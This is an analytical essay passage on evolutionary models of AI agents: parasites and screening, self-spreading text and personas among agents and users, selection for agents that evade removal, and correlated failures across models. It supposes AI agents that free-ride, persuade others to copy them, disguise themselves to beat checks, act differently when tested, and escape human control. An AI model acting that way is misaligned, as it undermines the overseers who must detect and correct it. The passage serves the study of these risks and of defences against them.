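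In the surviving runs, the replicators evolved defences. One was to copy more slowly. Before copying its partner, a program overwrote itself with its own code, which usually changed nothing but took time. In the example above, this would add 60 steps to every copy, so a replicator would take 120 steps and a parasite 80. The parasite would then copy 1.5 times as fast as the replicator, down from 3 times.

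In another defence, replicators copied a partner only if it contained an instruction that passed control back. Older parasites lacked this instruction, so replicators stopped copying them and even tied them up in long, useless reactions. But new parasites soon had it, because they arose directly from replicators that had lost other parts of their code. The replicators then evolved further checks. At one point in the run that Hickinbotham and colleagues examined most closely, only 323 of 5,671 reactions were parasitic. A parasite that could pass every check had to carry almost as much code as a replicator, so it was hardly any faster to copy.

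Once parasites were rare, the checks brought little benefit and still took time. The replicators lost them, and parasites came back.

The grid helped replicators survive parasites. In earlier versions of Stringmol, any program could meet any other, and parasites could wipe out the whole population at any time. On a grid, parasites destroy the replicators near them and then die out locally, while replicators from elsewhere move into the empty space. In *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation*, Colizzi and Hogeweg (2016) found a similar pattern in a simpler model. Strong parasites in that model even led replicators to copy others more readily, because groups that did so spread faster into the space parasites had emptied.

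### Hosts that can refuse

Stringmol's replicators acquired their checks by mutation, but the people who run AI agents can install checks before any parasite appears. Before helping with a request or storing a file, an agent can look at who sent it and what it would do, and can refuse.

Almost every AI agent runs on somebody else's computing power, so only those that give nothing useful in return count as parasites. Examples would be an agent that collects other agents' results and never shares its own, or one that persuades other agents to start copies of it at their owners' expense.

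Suppose hosts would give a parasite p copies per generation and an honest agent h copies if they accepted every request. They catch and refuse a share q of the parasites' requests, but also wrongly refuse a share f of the honest ones. A parasite then gets p(1 − q) copies and an honest agent gets h(1 − f). By the replicator equation, parasites gain share when

**p(1 − q) > h(1 − f)**

Solving for q shows that parasites lose share when q exceeds 1 − (h/p)(1 − f). If hosts copy parasites 1.5 times as fast and never refuse an honest request, they need to catch just over one third of parasites. If they instead wrongly refuse 5% of honest requests, they need to catch about 37%.

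| Parasite's copying rate relative to an honest agent's | Share to catch if f = 0 | If f = 5% | If f = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 33% | 37% | 47% |
| 3 times | 67% | 68% | 73% |
| 10 times | 90% | 90.5% | 92% |
| 100 times | 99% | 99.05% | 99.2% |

Fairly poor screening is therefore enough when parasites have a small advantage. Slower copying helped Stringmol's replicators for this reason, since reducing the parasites' advantage from 3 times to 1.5 times halves the share of them that hosts need to catch. An operator could deliberately reduce the advantage by charging a fixed fee for every new agent, provided parasites spread faster because their copies are cheaper.

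A stricter check can help parasites if it also refuses many more honest requests. Supp ​ose that, without a check, parasites make 1.5 copies for every copy honest agents make. A check that catches 40% of parasites and refuses 5% of honest requests leaves 0.9 parasite copies for every 0.95 honest ones, so the parasites' share of the population falls. A check that catches 60% of parasites but refuses half of all honest requests leaves 0.6 parasite copies for every 0.5 honest ones, so their share rises.

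Hosts also need checking to save more computing power than it uses. Suppose a check uses 1 unit of computing power and catches 80% of parasites, and each parasite that gets through wastes 100 units. If parasites make a share m of all requests, a check saves 80m units on average, which is more than it uses only if m is above 1/80, or 1.25%. Below that level, each host saves computing power by not checking, and the defence lapses, as it did in Stringmol.

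People and agents can foresee that the parasites would return if the check were removed. An operator can keep the check running, or store it and restore it within minutes, whereas Stringmol's replicators had to evolve theirs again. Foresight isn't enough if each host prefers to leave the checking to others, so the operator or an agreement among the hosts may have to require it.

There is little evidence from real agents so far. METR noticed no free-riding in the Hugging Face incident, but those agents could not gain extra copies by free-riding, so selection could not favour it.

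### When parasites plan too

So far q has been a fixed number. A parasite that can plan will look for ways to lower it.

Suppose a check catches 90% of parasitic requests, but a parasite can try again with a new disguise after each refusal. If each disguise has an independent chance of working, hosts refuse n of them in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ. After ten tries this is 35%, which is still just enough to stop a parasite with an advantage of 1.5 times. After eleven it is 31%, and the parasite gains share. (Honest agents can also try again, so f is close to zero here.)

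A host can keep q at 90% by permanently ignoring any sender it has refused once. The parasite may then return under another name, so hosts also need to make new identities expensive or hard to get. If hosts share records of the disguises they catch, a disguise that fails once will fail everywhere, and the parasite must keep inventing new ones. The outcome then depends on which side learns more from each attempt and how much work or money each new disguise takes.

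In Stringmol's later stages, a parasite could pass as an honest replicator only by carrying nearly all of the replicator's code. Hosts among AI agents could try to make disguise similarly difficult by testing what an agent contributes instead of how it looks. For example, an agent might have to complete a certain amount of useful work before it could ask others for help, so a parasite would have to contribute before it could benefit.

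A patient parasite might still work until hosts trust it and then stop. If gaining trust takes 10 units of work, and hosts would let a trusted agent take 50 units before noticing, the parasite gains 40. Hosts can prevent this by limiting what an agent can take to less than it has contributed. To do so, they must judge whether its work was any good, which is difficult for the same reason that owners struggle to tell capable agents from ones that only seem capable.

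### Text that spreads among agents

A parasite on AI agents can be a piece of text rather than another agent. If the text leads a language model to write it into messages, shared files or memories, the model does the work of copying it, much as a cell copies a virus.

Such text doesn't have to outgrow honest agents. If each affected agent would pass it to R others on average without screening, catching a share q of copies lowers that number to R(1 − q). As in an epidemic, the text dies out when this is below 1, which means

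**q > 1 − 1/R**

At R = 2, hosts have to catch more than half of all copies, and at R = 5, more than 80%.

*Share-Borne AI Virus*, one of several works from 2026 on this kind of spread, simulates groups of people with AI assistants. Its three largest simulations each had 30 people, and the assistants never communicated directly. Text could move between them only when one assistant saved something that another read later, a route that a ban on direct messages between agents would leave open. The simulations don't show how large R would be in a real office, because the researchers chose who shared with whom. They set up the sharing so that between two and six separate items could reach every assistant, to keep outbreaks from dying out or affecting everyone too easily.

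*Mind Viruses* (2026) describes self-spreading texts that researchers evolved for groups of language models. Many of the texts shared themes, such as consciousness and persistence, that had little to do with their subject. If successful texts resemble each other, a filter could look for the features they share. But the researchers identified these themes by hand, and once a filter was in use, selection would favour texts that spread without them.

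Text can also spread among agents without being a parasite. *Autoreflection* (2026) traces a case on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. On January 29, 2026, an assistant to a Muslim household in Singapore posted about *isnad*, the practice of judging a report about the Prophet Muhammad by the chain of people who handed it down. Another agent, a leading voice on cybersecurity on the site, popularised the word. Spreading it used a little of the owners' computing power, but agents may have gained a useful idea for checking their sources.

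The second agent also recommended a defence against harmful posts, in which an owner's main agent never reads the site. A temporary agent without access to passwords reads it instead and returns only a summary in a fixed format. If a harmful post influences the temporary agent, that agent still can't access the owner's accounts, and the post can spread further only if its effect survives the summary. This lowers R most for text that depends on its exact wording, but a persuasive idea could still get through.

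### Personas that spread through users

People can copy such text too. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes ChatGPT users who began posting on Reddit on behalf of an AI persona they believed they had awakened. Most of these personas came from GPT-4o. Many users published prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chats, along with files for restoring a particular persona later or moving it to another company's model. Lopez believes most of the personas harmed their users, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs.

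The evidence is weak. Lopez searched hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts by hand, gave no counts and found few transcripts of the original chats. This method also misses people who met such a persona, lost interest and never posted about it. Lopez tried a few of the shared prompts on GPT-5 and found that about half worked, which shows that some can work but gives little indication of how often.

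The personas may not have spread mainly from user to user. Cases became common in early April 2025, shortly after OpenAI updated GPT-4o on March 27, and Lopez considers that update the likely cause. Lopez also thinks that most users arrived at the main themes independently, since some were upset to see other people post what they had thought were their own insights. One model giving similar text to many users would produce this pattern without any spread between users. To show selection, somebody would have to count how often people reposted different prompts and find that some prompts left many more working copies than others.

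Lopez reports that the phenomenon declined in August 2025 and attributes this to OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o. The timing fits, but OpenAI brought the model back for paying users within days. If the removal did cause the decline, then a company, unlike a doctor fighting a virus, can remove most of such a text's hosts at once.

A reader of Lopez's post objected to the word "parasitic". The reader argued that users who believe a persona is sentient may be spreading its text to help it, and that nobody can predict which texts will spread without knowing why people pass them on. Lopez replied that users' good motives don't make a persona any less parasitic. That seems right, but it also matters what users get in return for their time. By Lopez's account, the effects on users ranged from preventing a suicide to causing one.

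The follow-up essay *Persona Parasitology* argues that the replicator is the pattern of text and the persona is only a symptom. If so, a persona could be sincerely friendly while the text that produces it spreads in ways that harm users, so people can't judge the text by how kind the persona seems.

The essay also predicts that harm will depend on how the text spreads. Suppose a mild persona gets its user to share one prompt a week for 20 weeks, while a harsher one gets its user to share five a week but loses that user after three weeks. The mild one produces 20 prompts and the harsh one 15, so in the long run selection favours mildness. During a rapid outbreak the harsh one may still spread faster, because after three weeks it has produced 15 prompts and the mild one only three. Text that passes directly between AI systems doesn't need a healthy user, so selection would not limit the harm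 it does to people.

*Persona Parasitology* predicts that if AI companies try to suppress these personas, less recognisable variants will appear within months. Researchers disagree about whether the same would happen, on a much larger scale, with AI systems that escape human control.

### The comparison with antibiotics

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will select most strongly for the ability to escape that control. They compare this with how bacteria and pests evolve resistance to antibiotics and pesticides.

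Suppose 1,000 agents are loose, and 10 of them are good at avoiding removal. Every agent starts one copy of itself per round, so the population doubles. Defenders then remove 90% of the ordinary agents but only 10% of the evasive ones.

| Round | Ordinary agents | Evasive agents | Evasive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| 1 | 198 | 18 | 8% |
| 2 | 40 | 32 | 45% |
| 3 | 8 | 58 | 88% |
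| 8 | 0 | 1,102 | 100% |

The defenders cut the number of loose agents from 1,000 to 66 in the first three rounds. By the eighth round, more agents are loose than at the start, and the original removal method works on almost none of them.

Müller and colleagues are right about the direction of selection, but imperfect control can still work. Public health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone. If evasive agents doubled each round and defenders removed 60% of them, every 10 would leave only 8, and they would die out even as they became a larger share of the remaining agents. To succeed, control has to keep even the best evaders below one surviving copy each.

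Doctors also reduce the risk of resistance by using several drugs at once. If one agent in a thousand can evade one control, and one in a thousand can evade another for unrelated reasons, only one in a million can evade both. But an agent that plans might find a single way around both controls, such as moving to a computer that neither covers.

An infection may contain billions of bacteria, including some that already resist an antibiotic, while a thousand loose agents contain far less random variation. The NESS points out, however, that AI systems could design the change they need. Defenders can also respond faster to agents than to bacteria, because a software company can send out an update in a day, while a new antibiotic takes years to develop.

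It is harder to tell whether a control works on AI than on bacteria. Stewart (2023), in *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, found that people working on antibiotic resistance had more reliable feedback than those working on the risks of advanced AI. Researchers can grow bacteria with a drug and see whether they die, but an AI agent may behave differently when it recognises a test.

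### The comparison with computer viruses

Boudry agrees that AI systems reproducing in the wild would be very hard to eliminate, and that trying to eliminate them would favour those best at evading detection and removal. He expects an arms race that neither side wins permanently. He thinks computer viruses are the closest comparison. Some viruses change their own code, and a new one may have an advantage at first, but defenders catch up long before it reaches every computer. Decades of this have not produced a catastrophe. He expects well-behaved AIs to help hunt down the others.

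This record is less reassuring than it looks, because people wrote the viruses. As Boudry and Friederich themselves observed, most computer viruses do not mutate. Those that do change their code mostly do so to evade antivirus software, and a person has to write any real improvement. We therefore know from decades of experience that human defenders can keep up with human attackers, but we know little about how they would fare against programs that redesign themselves after each failure.

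Defenders have also sometimes been too slow. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected about 90% of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes, although Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier. The damage was limited because only a small fraction of computers ran the vulnerable software and the worm did nothing except spread.

Defenders would probably have a better chance against large AI models than against computer worms. A worm can run on an ordinary computer, while large models could run in fewer places, and the chips they need would make them easier to notice. An agent made of text files could hide more easily, but the company that runs its model could cut it off if it could tell the agent from paying customers.

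Boudry adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. This is true of the species alive today, but those species descend from hosts that survived. In Stringmol, where every run began with hosts without defences, most populations died out. Boudry allows one exception, an AI with a slight advantage that improves itself too fast for anyone to respond, but considers it very implausible because nothing similar happens in other kinds of evolution. The lack of a precedent is weak evidence about replicators that can redesign themselves, because earlier kinds of evolution had no such replicators.

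An arms race without a winner can also do great harm. Boudry mentions antibiotics as another example of such a race. According to the Pulitzer Center, resistant bacteria already kill more than 35,000 people a year in the United States. The center also cites a *Lancet* forecast that such bacteria will be associated with 8.22 million deaths a year by the middle of the century.

Much depends on how far a new variant spreads before defenders respond. Suppose they need 30 days to recognise the variant and find a way to remove it. If it doubles every week, a single agent becomes about 20, and the contest looks like the one Boudry describes. If it doubles every day, it could reach a billion copies, and only a shortage of computers would stop it.

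## Diversity: whether a population splits into types or converges

A parasite that gets past one agent's defences can get past those of every exact copy, so the damage it does depends partly on how many types of agent there are. In the replicator experiments, Spiegelman's RNA converged on one size, while about a dozen size classes persisted in Tierra.

### What keeps several types alive

If two types compete for one resource and nothing else affects their success, the fitter type takes over. They can coexist if each has its own resource. Suppose a resource supplies 300 units of energy per round, the programs that can use it share it equally, and no program can use more than 5 units. If 100 programs use it, each gets 3 units, but if 10 use it, each gets 5. A type that uses a neglected resource therefore does well while it is rare and less well once it is common, so it neither dies out nor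 takes over. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection.

The advantage of rarity disappears when the resource is plentiful. If the supply rises to 30,000 units, each program gets 5 units whether there are 10 users or 3,000.

Parasites also give rare types an advantage, because parasites spread best on common hosts. Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2008), in *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems*, simulated molecules of 50 units on a grid, starting from a single type. That type copied its relatives by bonding to them through G and C, two of RNA's four building blocks. A parasite evolved that was copied through the same bonds. Its presence then favoured a new copier that used the other two, A and U, and a second parasite evolved to exploit that copier.

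At mutation rates between 0.4% and 1.5% per unit, more accurate copying allowed more types to evolve and persist. There was one type at 1.5%, two at 1.3%, three at 0.8% and four at 0.4%. Exact copying may also allow more types of AI agent to persist.

### Six species from one ancestor

Researchers at Caltech created Avida, a system that runs self-copying programs, in 1993. A program that performs certain calculations receives extra processor time and so copies itself sooner (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013, *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*).

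Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004), in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*, used Avida to test whether separate resources alone could split a population. They used a set-up from Cooper and Ofria (2002), in which the reward for a calculation falls as more programs perform it. Each of the nine calculations drew on its own resource. The population stayed at 3,000 programs, with no parasites, predators or spatial structure. Every run began with one ancestor that could do none of the calculations. Chow and colleagues varied the resource supply over a millionfold range, with 25 runs at each level.

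When resources were very scarce, calculating used more energy than it earned, and the programs lived on a basic energy allowance. At intermediate resource levels, the population split into several species, up to six in one run. Each of those six used more of at least one resource than any other species, and the least specialised used five of the nine resources. When Chow and colleagues put a species back into the community in small numbers, it grew to its usual abundance.

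At the highest level of supply, one species took over. The resources for the simplest calculations were so plentiful that the whole population could live on them, so the lesson about speed applied again and the fastest copier won. Something similar could happen among AI agents if demand for one kind of work, such as programming, were so large that every agent could find enough of it. An agent would then gain little by learning a rarer skill.

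In other Avida experiments, parasites take processor time from hosts. Fortuna and colleagues explain that a parasite can infect a host only if they share at least one calculation that both perform. Hosts escape by evolving to perform different calculations, parasites then evolve to perform those too, and new types of both keep appearing.

### What makes AI agents alike or different

A successful species in Avida had to spread one offspring at a time, but the owner of a successful AI model can copy it to every available computer within hours. Designers elsewhere can also imitate its methods, even without its files.

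General ability also removes some of the boundaries between niches. In Avida, each additional calculation took time, so no species was best at everything. A general language model needs only new instructions to work as a tutor, a programmer or a travel agent, and the instructions for one job do not slow it down at another.

A specialist can still survive by doing its job better or more cheaply, but only if the advantage lasts long enough to recover the cost of building it. Suppose a specialised model costs $20 million to build and earns 2 cents more per task than a general model would. At 10 million tasks a day, it recovers its cost in 100 days. If a new general model matches it after 50 days, the specialised model's owner loses $10 million.

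Price also divides the market. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They score 157.9, 156.2, 149.0 and 146.5 on its capabilities index, from Pro down to nano, the smallest. A buyer with millions of easy tasks has no reason to pay for the top version. But models of different sizes from one company may share training data and methods, so price tiers may do little to prevent shared flaws.

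Rival owners also keep populations apart, since a company rarely gives a competitor its best model. National rules can do the same. A rule that government agencies must buy domestic models, for example, shields those models from foreign competitors, much as an island shields a species from competitors on the mainland. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In a single open market, customers who wanted the most capable model would have had little reason to choose a Chinese one.

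### Convergence in Core War

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether separate lines of evolving programs come to resemble each other. The researchers used Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share one memory and try to crash each other. In each round, the language model GPT-4.1 mini wrote and revised warriors to find one that did well against all the earlier winners. The researchers ran this process 96 times, starting from a different human-written warrior each time.

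Kumar and colleagues then tested the winners against 317 human-written warriors. On average, winners from later rounds beat or tied with more of these opponents. Winners from different runs also became more alike in their results, although their code remained as varied as before. They compare this with how mammals and insects evolved eyes separately.

The convergence was weak. It did not occur in every run, and Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining many runs. Some of it may also have arisen just because the warriors won more often, since behaviour was measured by a warrior's results against each opponent. Suppose two warriors use unrelated methods and each beats half of its opponents. They would get different results against 50% of opponents. If each improved until it beat 80%, they would differ on only 32%, even if their methods were still unrelated.

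The experiment also gives little evidence on whether several types can coexist, because each run kept only one winner per round. Within a round, however, the search preserved variety, as the archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine did. The search sorted warriors by how many processes they started and how much memory they covered, and kept the best in each category. When Kumar and colleagues removed the categories, the search found weaker warriors.

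Kumar and colleagues' finding on cycles is more relevant to agents that plan. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, none can take over permanently, and all may persist. They found 77% fewer such cycles when new warriors had to face up to ten earlier winners than when they faced only the latest. Populations of agents that prepare for many possible rivals may therefore lack one of the causes of diversity among simpler replicators.

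### Similar answers and shared mistakes

Language models from different companies often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions and collected 50 answers to each question from each model. They converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored the similarity between lists, with 1 for a perfect match. Average similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

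The low score for unrelated questions makes the similarity look greater than it is. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that answers to the same question score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas. An average of 0.71 between two models may therefore reflect little more than the shared question. Some convergence remained, since Jiang and colleagues' pairs of answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs expressing different ideas.

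Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since ancient Greece, and neither study measured how often people make it today. Across twelve topics, asking for unusual metaphors reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but did not significantly increase the number of different ideas.

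For safety, it matters more whether models make the same mistakes than whether they use the same metaphors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
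| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also did so, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that trend continues, competition to build more accurate models will make the leading models' remaining errors more alike.

However, random guessing is a weak comparison. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, and if the answer key has mistakes, two accurate models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about excessive agreement can change drastically with the definition of independence and the choice of models and questions.

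Forecasting studies have a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. These high figures do not prove that the models share flaws, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If half of the events happen and two forecasters make unrelated guesses around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, their errors will still have a correlation of about 0.86.

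Evidence from programming is harder to dismiss because it compares actual failures with those expected if programs failed independently. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers twelve models, 224 problems and five programming languages. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. Taking a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, which found that programs written separately by people also had many failures in common.

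Kim and colleagues also simulated the effects on job applicants. Each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the firms ranked people at random. Some of the agreement among the models is reasonable, since good recruiters would also reject many of the same people. But an applicant whom the models misjudge in the same way has few other firms to try.

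### A new leader every seven weeks

The leading AI model changes often, which can make AI models seem diverse. GPT-4 held first place on Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median time in first place was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

This is turnover, which can be high in a population with no diversity. If all customers switched to each new leader at once, there would be 17 changes but only one type of agent at any time. Ecologists measure diversity by the effective number of types, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Five models with shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% count as about 4.4 types, even if their order never changes. One model with 97% and three with 1% each count as 1.06 types.

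Epoch AI's index measures the capability of models, not how many agents run on each one, so it cannot provide these shares. It does show that every model at the frontier since 2023 was developed in the United States, so the leaders come from a narrow group.

Avida populations can also stay diverse while their species change. In Chow and colleagues' runs, the number of species levelled off, although new species sometimes replaced old ones. In *Evolving ecosystems can change more than previously thought* (Olson, 2013), Avida communities evolved for about 120,000 generations, and the species at the end were drastically different from those at the halfway point.

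Rapid turnover can remove a flawed model before its flaw does much harm. This helps only if the next model lacks the flaw. Designers may pass the flaw on when they build on their last model or copy a rival's methods.

### The cost of a shared flaw

Suppose an owner runs 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of having a flaw that will destroy it. The expected loss is 10 agents, whether the agents are unrelated or exact copies. But if they are unrelated, the owner will almost certainly lose a few, with less than a 0.2% chance of losing more than 20. If they are exact copies, the owner has a 99% chance of losing none and a 1% chance of losing all 1,000.

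Using five models with 200 agents each is a compromise whose value depends on whether the models' flaws are independent. In the table's third row, half of each model's risk comes from a source all five share, such as training data.

| Population | Expected loss | Chance of losing any agents | Chance of losing all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unrelated agents | 10 | over 99.9% | practically zero |
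| Five models, independent flaws | 10 | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Five models, half of the risk shared | 10 | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 copies of one model | 10 | 1% | 1% |

If models' flaws are independent, moving from one model to five makes a total loss 100 million times less likely, but if half of the risk is shared, the same move only halves the chance of a total loss. An owner therefore learns little from counting suppliers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how models behave and checking whether those measurements predict which models fail together.

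Correlated errors also reduce the benefit of combining agents' forecasts. If N agents have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average forecast is about as reliable as that of N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 among agents running the same model, so ten of them were about as reliable as 1.4 independent ones. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time.

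Variety isn't always safer. If one flawed agent could cause a catastrophe by itself, the most important column in the table is the chance of losing any agents, and copies of one model do best there. A single model is also easier to test. In the earlier example, 300,000 test tasks gave an owner a 95% chance of catching a one-in-100,000 failure. If the owner split those tasks evenly among five models, the chance of catching such a failure in any particular model would be 45%.

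### Variety as insurance

RNA strands cannot keep a less successful type in reserve, but agents that plan could. Whether they would want to depends on their goals.

Suppose model X lets a lineage grow by 10% per round and model Y by 8%. Each has an independent 1% chance per round of failing and destroying every agent that runs on it. A lineage that uses only X has a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds. One that splits its agents equally between X and Y, and restores the balance after every round, has a 99% chance. But using only X gives a larger expected size, about 5,040 times the starting size compared with about 2,020. An agent that wants its lineage to survive would therefore split it between the models, while one that wants the most copies on average would use only X.

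Selection can also remove the careful lineages before a model failure makes their insurance useful. As long as neither model fails, the mixed lineage grows by 9% per round, more slowly than its rival, and after 30 rounds it is 24% smaller. If every other lineage relies on X, a failure of X will eventually leave only the mixed lineage, provided it survives until then.

Planning agents might also want variety in some traits but not others. Different code or training would protect a lineage against shared flaws, but its members could become rivals if their goals differed. A lineage might therefore vary its code and training while keeping the same goals, and this kind of variety would not protect anyone else from those goals.

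Some owners have good reason to pay for variety themselves, because they would bear the losses from errors their agents share. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), a design for managing investments with AI agents, recommends using models from several families because shared errors could turn 21 apparently different investment methods into "a single hidden bet".

In other cases, most of the benefit of diversity goes to other people. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared system can suit each user and still make society worse off, as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains. Suppose 1,000 hospitals choose between two models that each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and the more popular one saves each hospital $100 a year. If all the hospitals' systems fail at once, patients have nowhere else to go, which causes $50 million of additional harm. This harm averages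 $500,000 a year if every hospital uses the popular model. If half of them used the other model and its flaws were independent, the average would fall to $5,000, at a total cost of $50,000 a year. No single hospital has a reason to switch, because it would pay $100 more a year and its system would be just as likely to fail.

Someone who bears the combined loss would have to pay, such as a government, an insurer that covers all the hospitals, or the hospitals themselves under a binding agreement. A regulator could also require each hospital to have a backup from a different model family. Storing old models is even cheaper because the files need only disk space, whereas a rare species must keep reproducing to survive. Stored files let an owner rebuild after a failure, but preventing harm on the day of the failure requires that some of the agents already in use differ from the rest.
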